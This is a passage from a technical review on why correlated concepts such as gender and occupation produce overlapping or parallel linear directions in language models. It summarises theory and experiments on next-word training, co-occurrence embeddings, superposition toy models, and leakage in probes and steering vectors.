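*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) presents a small mathematical model of next-word prediction in which both kinds of context occur. The model has m binary concepts joined in a graph. Linked concepts depend on each other directly, and each concept is independent of all the others once its neighbours are known. Every combination of concept values has its own word, so there are 2ᵐ words.

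A context fixes some concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the relative probability of "king" and "queen" depends only on how often rulers are male. Each of the m concepts can be fixed at 0, fixed at 1 or left open, so there are 3ᵐ kinds of context.

Gender and occupation give four words and nine kinds of context, eight of which are compatible with a parallelogram. For example, a context that establishes the occupation as nurse should give FN a probability of 0.8, MN 0.2, and the two engineer words zero. Gender and occupation are independent in this context because occupation does not vary, and a parallelogram can approximate these probabilities arbitrarily well if the occupation score is large enough. The exception is the context that leaves both concepts open, because its correct probabilities are those in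 the table, where gender and occupation are correlated.

Jiang and colleagues' first theorem concerns the odds between two words that differ in a single concept, such as gender. If the model gives these odds the same value for every such pair and in every context that leaves gender open, then the differences between the paired word vectors are parallel, at least within the space that the vectors of those contexts span. This is because all the differences have the same inner product with each of these context vectors, and so the same projection onto that space. The theorem does not apply outside that space, because a context that fixes gender gives one word of each pair a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

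Concepts that are all independent meet this condition, but gender and occupation in the table do not, since the odds of female against male are 4 to 1 among nurses and 1 to 4 among engineers. For such cases, Jiang and colleagues prove a weaker result in an appendix. If a concept has k neighbours in the graph, its differences lie in a space of at most 2ᵏ dimensions. The limit for gender is two dimensions if occupation is its only neighbour, and 1,024 if it has ten neighbours. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, a limit of 1,024 restricts very little.

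Even this weaker result depends on a strong assumption, because the assumption also covers words that the context rules out. In a context where the word must refer to a nurse, both engineer words have a probability of zero, so the data don't constrain their ratio. But the theorem requires the model to give them the same 4-to-1 odds as the nurse words. If a model did, the differences would all have the same projection and one dimension would be enough. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on what training does with pairs of words that are both nearly impossible.

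### Why near-zero probabilities straighten directions

A softmax never gives a word a probability of exactly zero. In a context about a woman, where the probability of "king" should be close to zero, training keeps increasing the gap between the scores of "queen" and "king", because a larger gap always lowers the loss. If the odds should be 4 to 1 instead, the loss is lowest when the gap is 1.39, the natural log of 4, and training stops changing the gap there.

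Jiang and colleagues show what happens when only the first kind of pressure operates. They take the contexts that fix one concept and nothing else, and hold the vectors of those contexts constant. Separating each pair of words is then a classification problem with an exponential loss. Earlier work showed that on such problems gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce the loss, converges to the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the context vectors, which are the same for every pair, so the vector differences between words paired by gender all become parallel as training continues.

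If training also updates the context vectors, they line up with the word differences. For a loss of exp(−u · v), each step adds a small multiple of v to u and the same multiple of u to v. The sum u + v keeps its direction and grows, while the difference u − v shrinks, so the two vectors end up pointing the same way. The full theorem assumes that the vectors start out orthogonal, with all the context vectors the same length and all the word differences the same length. Random starting vectors in a high-dimensional space roughly satisfy this.

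These theorems leave out the contexts that produce the 2.77, but they suggest how a model can fit it. Suppose, with invented lengths, that the difference between FN and MN is 10 units along a shared gender direction and 1.39 units along a perpendicular direction, and that the difference between FE and ME is 10 units along the gender direction and 1.39 units opposite to the perpendicular one. A unit context vector in the perpendicular direction can then produce the table's probabilities exactly. The cosine between the two differences is about 0.96. If the shared part were only 3 units long, the cosine would be 0.65.

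For strongly correlated pairs, this account predicts nearly parallel directions with a small bend. The bend should matter less for concepts that context often makes certain, such as the language of a text, than for concepts about which context usually gives only weak evidence. But the theorems describe the limit of infinite training, so we can't use them to predict how long the shared part becomes in a real model.

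### Orthogonality with and without a link

Jiang and colleagues also prove an orthogonality result for models that have learned the right probabilities. It concerns two words that differ only in concept i, and a context that leaves i open. If the context is changed so that it also fixes another concept, j, which is separated from i in the graph, the change in the context vector is orthogonal to the difference between the two word vectors. If each concept also has one direction, shared by words and contexts, the word directions for i and j are orthogonal to each other. This orthogonality is under the ordinary inner product, which may explain why that inner product worked fairly well for LLaMA-2.

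But the first step of the proof does not need the two concepts to be separated in the graph. In the table, female and male nurses have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 when the context leaves occupation open, and 0.8 and 0.2 when it specifies nursing. The ratio is 4 to 1 both times, because ruling out the engineers doubles both probabilities. Specifying nursing must therefore not change the score difference between FN and MN, however strongly the concepts are correlated.

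A strong correlation breaks the other assumption, that each concept has one direction. The ratio of women to men is 4 to 1 among nurses and 1 to 4 among engineers, and no single gender direction can produce both ratios in the same context. If a model comes close to having one direction per concept, those directions can also be nearly orthogonal, so near-orthogonality is not evidence that the model treats the concepts as unrelated.

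The model also assumes that a context either fixes a concept or gives no direct information about it. This leaves out the common case where a context only makes a concept more likely, as "On the ward I met a" does for "nurse".

### Simulations with mild correlations

To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues generated random graphs of three to seven concepts, sampled combinations of values from them, and trained a model to predict each full combination with some values hidden at random. The vectors had as many dimensions as there were concepts. For each concept, they computed how the vector changed when only that concept changed, under every setting of the other concepts, and measured the average cosine between these differences. They trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small sample of the data, and repeated the experiment with Adam, a common variant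 that adapts the size of its steps.

| Concepts | Word differences (SGD) | Context differences (SGD) | Word differences (Adam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.910 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.985 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| 7 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.966 |

Directions of different concepts were nearly orthogonal, even for concepts linked in the graph. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because the vectors are long. To produce probabilities near zero, the word and context differences for one concept must have a large inner product, which requires long vectors. The inner products between different concepts only have to match moderate odds, and a moderate inner product between two long vectors means a cosine near zero.

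These results are weaker evidence about strongly correlated concepts, because the simulated correlations were mild. Jiang and colleagues drew each conditional probability at random from between 0.3 and 0.7, so any two differ by at most 0.4, and by 0.13 on average. In the nurse example, the two differ by 0.6. The correlation between two concepts joined by a single link can't exceed 0.4 in these simulations. The reported cosines are also averages over many random graphs, so a few pairs with very different cosines would barely change them.

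The small number of dimensions may also have raised the cosines. The simulations allowed one dimension per concept, but two concepts with the table's probabilities need a third dimension for an exact fit. The vector of the context that leaves both concepts open would have to be perpendicular to both the average gender difference and the average occupation difference, which is possible in a plane only if those two differences are parallel.

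In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues came closer to a very strong correlation by giving some combinations of values a probability of zero, as if the data contained no male nurses at all. The word differences still had an average cosine of 0.951 with 10 concepts and 0.896 with 12, but the cosines of the context differences fell to 0.777 and 0.551. They suggest that the cause may be insufficient training or the extra near-zero probabilities that the missing combinations create. However, they chose the missing combinations at random, so the experiment did not make any particular pair of concepts go together.

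They also looked for the predicted match between context and word directions in LLaMA-2. They took the same passages in two languages from a collection of translated books and averaged the differences between the context vectors. The French-to-Spanish context direction was more similar to the French-to-Spanish word direction than to those for unrelated concepts, though the cosines were much lower than in the simulations. This is useful evidence because the context direction came from text, unlike a steering vector computed from the covariance of the word vectors. But languages are an easy case, because translation changes the language and leaves most of the meaning alone. Like Park and colleagues' theory, this one covers only a model's last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out.

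### Too few kinds of context

A model can also end up with separate directions for "nurse" among women and among men because its training contexts were not varied enough. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with three concepts, writing 110 for a word whose first two concepts have the value 1 and whose third has the value 0. If a model learns only from contexts that concern the first concept, the word vectors form two clusters, one for each value of that concept. Adding contexts that concern the second concept splits these clusters, but the direction for the second concept then depends on the value of the first. The step from 100 to 110 is parallel to the step from 101 to 111 but not to the step from 000 to 010, although all three change only the second concept.

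In the running example, "engineer to nurse" would be one direction for women and another for men. A researcher who estimated it from sentences about women would get a vector that worked less well on sentences about men. This can happen even when the concepts are uncorrelated in the data. The training loss constrains word vectors only through their inner products with the contexts that occur, so if training never requires predicting occupation in a certain kind of context, the loss doesn't make the two directions agree. Training on more kinds of context separates the concepts again.

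Training need not include every kind of context. With 10 concepts, there are 1,024 possible subsets that a context could fix. When Jiang and colleagues ran simulations with at most 50 of these subsets, picked at random, the average cosine of the word differences was 0.974, and with at most 100 it was 0.957. In ordinary text, the missing contexts are probably less evenly spread, since contexts about unusual combinations such as male nurses are rare.

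### Theories based on co-occurrence

Another line of work derives directions from how often words occur near each other. It studies methods such as word2vec, which gives each word one fixed vector, so "nurse" has the same vector in every sentence. The inner product of two such vectors approximates the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))], where P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j close together. PMI is positive for words that occur together more often than chance.

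In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues describe each word by a list of binary attributes, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not. Their central assumption is that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. Sharing a gender makes two words occur together more often by some factor, sharing royalty does so by another factor, and the factors multiply. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per attribute, so each attribute has its own axis in the space of word vectors. The four words that combine any two attributes then form an exact parallelogram.

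For correlated concepts the assumption fails, because "nurse" is more frequent near "she" than near "he". The occupation of one word then matters to the gender of its neighbour. A small extension of the theory shows the consequence. Code gender and occupation as +1 or −1, write g and o for a word's values, and add a cross term to the PMI:

PMI(i, j) = a gᵢgⱼ + b oᵢoⱼ + c (gᵢoⱼ + oᵢgⱼ)

Under this extension, the word vectors still form a parallelogram, because changing gender adds the same vector whatever the occupation. But correlation tilts the two directions towards each other, so they are no longer orthogonal. Their cosine is c / √(ab), which is 0.6 if a and b are 0.5 and c is 0.3. In the latent-variable model, by contrast, the directions stay nearly orthogonal, but the word vectors don't form an exact parallelogram when the context is undecided.

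An unbalanced vocabulary would have a different effect from correlated text. Suppose a language had many words for female nurses and few for male ones, but the attributes still affected co-occurrence independently. The PMI between any two remaining words would be unchanged, so the directions would stay orthogonal under the ordinary inner product. Whitening would overcorrect and make them non-orthogonal. Korchinski and colleagues tested a sparse vocabulary by keeping only 15% of the possible words in a simulation with 12 attributes, and the analogies still held. However, they removed words at random, which leaves the attributes uncorrelated.

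Korchinski and colleagues also found that, in word vectors built from Wikipedia data, analogies such as king is to queen as man is to woman remained accurate even after they deleted the co-occurrence counts for all pairs such as "king" and "queen". They explain that the direction between the paired words survives because it comes from how each word relates to the whole vocabulary, and the deleted counts are a tiny share of the total. By the same reasoning, deleting only the sentences in which "nurse" occurs near "she" would probably do little to separate the concepts if many other words near "nurse" are also associated with women.

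Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, apply this kind of theory to concepts that are not separable, such as "animal" and "bird". They assume that words occur together more often the closer they are in WordNet, a database that links English nouns to the broader categories they belong to. In their data, the co-occurrence measure fell by a factor of about 3.4 with each step through the tree of organisms. They prove that the strongest component of the word vectors reflects depth in the tree and that the next components separate broad branches first, then narrower ones, for example animals from plants and then birds from fish. They report the same pattern in the output word vectors of Gemma 2B.

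The orthogonality in Nava and Wyart's theory comes from symmetry. "Bird" and "fish" are equally far from "flower" in the tree, so they occur near "flower" equally often, and the contrast between bird and fish cancels out for every word outside the animal branch. If occupation is correlated with gender, "nurse" and "engineer" occur near words for women at different rates, so the contrast between them does not cancel out for those words. Nava and Wyart treat departures from the tree pattern as noise, which leaves the geometry roughly intact if it is small. A strong association between two concepts is a systematic departure, so their robustness argument does not cover it.

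*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes concepts as principal components of the statistics of the training data. When concepts are strongly correlated, the components need not match them. If gender and occupation are each coded as +1 or −1 and have a correlation of 0.6, the first component is their sum, which separates female nurses from male engineers and accounts for 80% of the variance. The second is their difference, which separates male nurses from female engineers. Neither component matches gender or occupation alone, but adding and subtracting the two components recovers both concepts.

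In some simple networks, training picks up the strongest components first. A model that learned this way would distinguish female nurses from male engineers before it learned that gender and occupation can vary separately. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* looked for such an order in copies of two Pythia models saved at different stages of training. For each of 12 properties, including parts of speech and types of noun, it measured the share of the loss gradient that fell along the directions from which a probe could read the property. This share peaked before the probe's accuracy rose fastest for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. The properties did not include gender or occupation, so the paper did not test the prediction about correlated pairs.

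### How often the words occur together

Whether a model forms a linear representation seems to depend on how often it has seen the relevant words together. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the model's internal vector for the subject ("France") to its final vector for the object ("Paris"). They then used the map to edit the subject's vector and counted how often this made the model produce a different, chosen object. They call this rate causality and treat a relation as almost perfectly linear if its rate is above 0.9.

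The average number of times a relation's subjects and objects occurred in the same training sequence had a correlation of 0.82 with causality, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for object frequency alone. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B, regardless of when in training a relation reached these thresholds. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing a few examples, but causality was only 44%, so the model knew many of the facts even though the linear map did not capture how it recalled them.

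The evidence is correlational, since Merullo and colleagues did not change the frequencies and retrain the models. Relations that people write about often may also be simpler or more regular. A linear map for a relation also differs from a direction for a binary concept, and Merullo and colleagues left associations such as the one between "pilot" and men for future work.

If the finding extends to concepts like gender and occupation, rare combinations are harder to represent linearly because the model has seen too few examples of them, not because they are a small share of the total. Trillions of words of training text may mention male nurses many thousands of times, even if female nurses outnumber them four to one. More text of the same kind would therefore help the model reach such thresholds. It would not change the probabilities in a context that leaves both gender and occupation open,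 where the log odds ratio would still be 2.77.

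## Correlated concepts when there are more concepts than dimensions

The theories of next-word training above mostly allow at least one dimension per concept, but real models probably represent many more concepts than they have dimensions. The vector space of LLaMA-2-7B has at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions. If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Reading one concept from a vector then also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

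This limit holds for every inner product, so a model of this size has no causal inner product if it represents more than 4,096 concepts that are all separable from one another.

Still, having more concepts than dimensions doesn't force any two particular concepts to overlap much. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the largest overlap. If n directions share d dimensions, the largest absolute cosine between any two of them is at least √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))). For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.016. Small overlaps can add up when many concepts are present at once, but a cosine of 0.3 between gender and occupation would need another explanation.

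### The 2022 toy model

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of numbers into a shorter one and then rebuild the original. Each number in the original list stands for a concept, which they call a feature. The network multiplies the list x by a matrix W to get a shorter vector h = Wx, then rebuilds the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b is a list of learned constants. The direction of feature i is column i of W, written wᵢ.

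With five features and two dimensions, the features the network stored depended on how rare they were. When they were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and did not represent the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

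Shi and colleagues analyze the simplest case, in which two independent features are each present with probability p and the network has only one number to store them in. It can add 1 for the first feature and subtract 1 for the second. A ReLU reads the first feature from positive values and the second from negative ones. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If p is 0.05, that happens in one text out of 400, and the ReLU reading recovers about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear reading recovers only 50%, however rare the features are, so a poor result from a linear probe doesn't necessarily mean that a concept is missing.

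Opposite directions work here because the features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues used independent features like these in most of their experiments. *The Persian Rug* (2024) analyzes a similar toy model mathematically. It leaves correlated data for future work, although it predicts significant correlations between features in real data.

### Two correlated concepts in one dimension

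Suppose two concepts f₁ and f₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1, with positive correlation ρ. A network with one dimension stores h = a f₁ + b f₂, where a² + b² = 1. The variance of h is 1 + 2abρ, which is largest when a and b are equal. The best linear code therefore gives both concepts the same direction and stores (f₁ + f₂)/√2. It keeps 1 + ρ of the total variance of 2 and loses the scaled difference (f₁ − f₂)/√2, which has variance 1 − ρ. Elhage and colleagues describe the same outcome for correlated pairs in their model.

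Any positive correlation is enough to give the concepts the same direction. The size of the correlation determines how much information the shared direction loses. For the invented sentences about nurses and engineers, the shared direction is the first principal component described earlier, which keeps 80% of the variance. With the same +1 and −1 coding, it gives these results:

| Sentence about a | Number of sentences | Gender, occupation | Stored value | Values read back |
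|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 400 | 1, 1 | 1.41 | 1, 1 |
| Female engineer | 100 | 1, −1 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Male nurse | 100 | −1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Male engineer | 400 | −1, −1 | −1.41 | −1, −1 |

The code represents the 800 typical sentences perfectly. For the other 200, no decoder, linear or nonlinear, can tell a male nurse from a female engineer, because both have a stored value of 0. Steering towards "female" is also the same operation as steering towards "nurse".

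With two dimensions, the network can store the two concepts along orthogonal directions and reconstruct both without error, however strongly they are correlated. The directions have to be orthogonal because the network reads each concept along the same direction it used to store it. If the reading and storing directions could differ, any two directions that are not parallel would work equally well. The same freedom leaves the angles in a language model's last layer undetermined.

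### When interference helps

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) replaced the artificial features with words from real text. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, after removing very common ones such as prepositions. Each training example is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones recording which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained the network of Elhage and colleagues to compress and rebuild about 1.6 million such lists. Each word's presence is a concept with two values, and the correlations between these concepts come from the text.

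Before the ReLU and the constant, the rebuilt value of concept i is the sum of two parts:

‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ, where the sum runs over every other concept j.

The first part is the signal and the second is the interference. Interference between independent concepts is noise that the network has to keep small or filter out, but interference between correlated concepts is also evidence about the concept being read. In the one-dimensional code for gender and occupation, the value read back for gender is half the gender value plus half the occupation value. For a sentence about a woman, the signal contributes 0.5, and the interference contributes 0.3 on average because the occupation is usually "nurse". The average reading is therefore 0.8, compared with 0.5 if the concepts were uncorrelated.

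Prieto and colleagues show that the best linear network reconstructs every concept exactly if the concepts vary together in no more independent patterns than the network has dimensions. The interference on concept i is then (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ, which adds to the concept's own signal, ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ, to give its true value, fᵢ. The statistics of real text only approximate this condition, so some harmful interference remains.

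The names of the Beatles show both kinds of interference. When "Beatles" was the only input word, the network recovered almost none of it. In real passages, the network recovered more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the members' surnames, because words that occur with them added to the network's output for them. In 81% of the validation passages containing "Beatles", the network recovered the word better with the surrounding words than without them. When related words appeared without "Beatles", a negative constant and the ReLU usually suppressed the false output.

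The same arrangement makes the network worse at reconstructing unusual combinations. "December" helps it reconstruct "Christmas", which often appears in the same passage. But when "Christmas" appeared on its own, its reconstructed value was only about 0.2 instead of 1.

### Why tight bottlenecks and weight decay favour clusters

When directions overlap according to how correlated their concepts are, the directions for related words form clusters. Prieto and colleagues found such clusters with 200 dimensions, including groups of verbs, names and sports terms. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

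Representing concepts in clusters takes a smaller sum of squared weights than giving each concept its own direction. If each of the 10,000 concepts has its own direction of length about 1, and a ReLU removes the interference, the squared weights sum to about 10,000. If the network stores only the 200 strongest patterns of variation in the text, they sum to 200. Weight decay therefore favours storing the patterns, and a tight bottleneck can store little else.

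In the nurse example, weight decay can make the two concepts' directions overlap even when the network has enough dimensions to keep them orthogonal. Suppose a linear network has two dimensions for the two concepts, and the penalty is 0.4 times the sum of the squared weights. The sum of gender and occupation has a variance of 1.6 and their difference has a variance of 0.4, so storing the difference reduces the error less for the same weight. The best network therefore stores the difference with smaller weights than the sum, and the cosine between the two directions is about 0.27. If the penalty coefficient rises to 0.8, the network drops the difference and the two directions merge. If the concepts were uncorrelated, the directions would stay orthogonal under either penalty.

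Without weight decay, the overlap disappears as the number of dimensions approaches the number of concepts, because overlap only adds error once the network has enough dimensions to reconstruct every concept separately. Prieto and colleagues show this with 12 artificial concepts representing months, where neighbouring months tend to occur together. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the network arranged the months in a circle, following their correlations. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it used pairs of opposite directions and relied on the ReLU. With 12, each month had its own direction, orthogonal to the others.

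In the network trained on Wikipedia text, different groups of words separated at different network sizes. The months became nearly orthogonal at a size where the Roman numerals still had overlapping directions arranged in numerical order. With 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover at least half of the variance of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder.

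Even words that the network represented poorly, with less than 30% of their variance recovered, were in sensible clusters, because their directions mostly reflected the words around them. Neat arrangements can also arise without correlation. When Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the compass direction from one US city to another, its vectors contained a map of the cities because the task required their coordinates, although no two cities were correlated in the data.

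### Do separate training runs agree?

If correlations determine the arrangement, networks that start from different random weights should arrive at similar arrangements. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, as part of a study of why small changes to an input can fool a network. Their small networks received evidence for several classes, passed it through a bottleneck with a third as many dimensions as classes, and had to pick the class with the most evidence.

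They generated three kinds of evidence: evidence that was independent across classes, evidence in which pairs of classes appeared together, and evidence with a global pattern in which the classes formed a ring and neighbours tended to appear together. For each kind and each size, they trained ten networks, computed the cosines between all the class directions within each network, and correlated these cosines across the 45 pairs of networks. A correlation of 1 would mean that two networks had the same arrangement of class directions, apart from a rotation or reflection.

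| Classes | Dimensions | Independent | Paired | Global ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The 45 comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same ten networks, but the difference between the global ring and the other conditions is too large for this to matter. When correlations link all the concepts, the data largely determines their arrangement.

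Gender and occupation are more like the paired condition, where the similarity was much lower. With 30 classes, only 15 of the 435 pairs of directions belong to classes that appear together, so the other 420 dominate the score. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that the angle between two paired classes varies from run to run. Stevinson and colleagues report that the directions of paired classes were consistently orthogonal.

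The tasks differ, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the shared directions in the bag-of-words study. To choose between two classes that appear together, a network has to represent which has more evidence, and a shared direction loses this information. A network that rebuilds a list is scored on its average accuracy, so it can do well by storing what correlated concepts have in common. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the effect of correlation depends on the training objective and on how the features are distributed.

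The pattern can also disappear when a network gets better at its task. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch on ten classes of images, and the classes ended up in similar arrangements across runs. When they instead started from a network already trained on millions of images, accuracy was close to 100% and the classes were evenly spaced, in an order that varied between runs. They suggest that overlaps in the classifiers trained from scratch reflected which classes the networks confused.

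### From small autoencoders to gender and occupation

These small networks show that correlation can make directions overlap, but they are weak evidence about how large the overlap is in a language model. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The small networks are trained to reconstruct their input, whereas a language model is trained to predict the next word and can read a concept along a different direction from the one it used to store it. Prieto and colleagues did train a small transformer and again found clusters and a circle of months, but its task was to recover which words had already appeared, which is still a kind of reconstruction. Their linear theory also doesn't establish when a nonlinear network will use correlations and when it will filter out interference.

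Training on next-word prediction probably separates gender and occupation more than training on reconstruction would. After a sentence about a male nurse, the next pronoun is likely to be "he" and the next noun may be "patient". After one about a female engineer, "she" and "bridge" are more likely. A model that stored only the sum of the two concepts would get both wrong. Gender also matters in a large share of text, which is a good reason to expect a model to use a whole dimension for it.

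This account predicts that the representations of rare occupations will overlap with gender more than those of common occupations, much as the representation of "Beatles" overlapped with those of the words around it. It also predicts more overlap in small models and in models trained with strong weight decay. If the directions overlap, the model should represent "nurse" more weakly in a sentence about a man. None of the experiments above tested these predictions, because none examined gender and occupation.

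Concepts may also overlap for reasons other than a shortage of dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) distinguishes incidental interference, where a model reuses the same dimensions for unrelated concepts that rarely occur together, from structural interference, where concepts share dimensions because they are related, as the days of the week are. An overlap between "female" and "nurse" would be structural in this sense, because it would come from a regularity in the text. But unlike the order of the days, that regularity is not part of what either word means, and a researcher who wants to change only one of the concepts would still have to remove the overlap.

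## How correlation leaks into an estimated concept direction

Even if a language model represented gender and occupation in perfectly separate directions, estimates of those directions from text could overlap. To see how much overlap estimation alone can produce, we can assume such a model and apply the usual methods to the invented sentences about nurses and engineers, in which 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses.

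With female coded as W = 1 and nurse as Z = 1, suppose the model turns each sentence into the vector

h = W·u + Z·v + noise

where u and v are orthogonal and have length 1. Changing the gender moves the vector one unit along u, and changing the occupation moves it one unit along v. The noise stands for everything else about the sentence. It has variance s in every direction and does not depend on W or Z. The correct gender direction is u, so any v in an estimate is leakage.

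| Method | Gender direction it returns |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | u + 0.6v |
| Linear discriminant, s = 1 | u + 0.52v |
| Linear discriminant, s = 0.01 | u + 0.04v |
| Difference of means within each occupation | u |
| Sentence pairs, a tenth of which also change engineer to nurse | u + 0.1v |
| Sentence pairs that swap "he" for "she" and leave the occupation open | u + 0.6v |

### Difference of means

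Let u be the gender direction and v the occupation direction. The average vector of the sentences about women is u + 0.8v, because 80% of them are about nurses. The average for men is 0.2v, because 20% of them are about nurses. Subtracting gives u + 0.6v, which has a cosine of 0.86 with the gender direction and 0.51 with the occupation direction. Collecting more sentences of the same kind reduces the noise in this estimate but doesn't remove the 0.6v. Steering with this vector pushes the representation 0.6 units towards "nurse" for every unit towards "female".

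The leak is larger if the model represents the other concept more strongly. If changing the occupation moved the vector five units instead of one, the difference of means would be u + 3v, and its cosine with the gender direction would be only 0.32.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of leak in language models by deliberately introducing a correlation, in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the example instructions into five topics. One set of examples kept the natural mix of topics, and another set of the same size drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They computed each steering vector by subtracting the mean over all concepts from the mean of the target concept. With the skewed examples, the vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering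 score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic component from the vector raised the score to 0.583, so the leaked topic seems to account for the whole loss.

Xenos and colleagues also propose a correction that does not need topic labels. It keeps only the directions along which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of the other concepts. This reduced the cosine with the topic direction to 0.071 and gave a score of 0.543. But the correction would not help in the nurses and engineers example, because the sentences about women and the sentences about men vary equally in every direction.

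### Why a probe uses the other concept

A linear discriminant is a probe that looks for the direction that best separates two groups relative to the spread within each group. It multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix. Among the women, the mixture of nurses and engineers adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the variance along v, and the same is true among the men. The variance within each group is therefore s along u and s + 0.16 along v. Dividing each part of u + 0.6v by its variance, and then multiplying everything by s, gives

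u + 0.6 · s / (s + 0.16) · v

With s = 0.01, the typical noise is a tenth of the distance between male and female. The probe can predict gender almost perfectly from u, so using occupation would only add unwanted spread, and the leak is 0.04. With s = 1, the noise is as large as the distance, so occupation is a useful second clue and the leak rises to 0.52. As s grows further, the leak approaches 0.6, the value for the difference of means.

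This leak raises the probe's overall accuracy on data with the same correlation. With s = 1 and normally distributed noise, the leaky probe identifies the gender correctly in 71.7% of the sentences, compared with 69.1% for a probe that uses only u. On female engineers and male nurses, however, the leaky probe's accuracy is 58.5%, compared with 69.1% for u alone. The leak can therefore be detected only by measuring accuracy on these atypical sentences.

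A discriminant can also leak more than the difference of means does. If the noise variance is 1 along u but only 0.01 along v, the model represents occupation much more clearly than gender, and the leak is 0.6 × 1 / 0.17, or about 3.5. The "gender" probe would then mostly detect occupation. This could easily happen when sentences name the person's job but contain only subtle cues about gender.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, studied how well a probe can detect a concept from correlated clues alone. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars. For each object, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images that contained it and 50 that did not. They then trained a second probe whose positive examples were 50 images that the first probe had wrongly classified as containing the object. The second probes never saw their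 object in training, but they still classified test images with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two probes for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for probes for different but related objects, such as sink and toilet.

This result shows that high accuracy is weak evidence that a probe has found the intended concept, but the result probably overstates how much of an ordinary probe is spurious. Some of the misclassified images may resemble the object, as a cow resembles a horse, and the features they share could be a legitimate part of the concept. Choosing images by the first probe's errors also makes the second probe more similar to the first.

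### Whitening before fitting

Probe training often penalizes large weights, which can make probes leak more than the discriminant does. A concept with a large effect on the vector needs only a small weight. If the occupation moves the vector five units, a weight of 0.2 on v changes the probe's output as much as a weight of 1 on u, so the penalty favours occupation. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same thing happens without a penalty when a flat boundary can separate the training data, because training then tends towards the smallest weights that give every example at least a fixed margin from the boundary.

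Their remedy is to whiten the internal vectors before fitting the probe. The whitening uses the covariance of the probe's training examples, whereas the causal inner product uses the covariance of the output word vectors. Holstege and colleagues prove what a whitened probe converges to in a simulated setting with one true feature, one correlated feature and many noise dimensions. With the correlation and the unit lengths of the nurse example, their result is again u + 0.6 · s / (s + 0.16) · v. Whitening therefore removes the bias toward strongly represented concepts, but it leaves the part of the leak that helps a noisy probe classify.

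Whitening has been tested on three benchmarks where an irrelevant attribute predicts the label. In Waterbirds, the background predicts the type of bird; in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, gender predicts hair colour; and in MultiNLI, negation words predict how two sentences are logically related. Whitening raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and attribute by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds, and also improved it on CelebA. On MultiNLI, the only language benchmark, the difference was not statistically significant.

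Holstege and colleagues point out that whitening helps only if the irrelevant attribute has a large effect on the vectors, and suggest that negation words may not have one. Negation may also be partly relevant to the answer. Similarly, if a model represented gender strongly and occupation weakly, an ordinary probe would already favour gender, so whitening would have less to correct.

### Directions that read a concept but do not steer it

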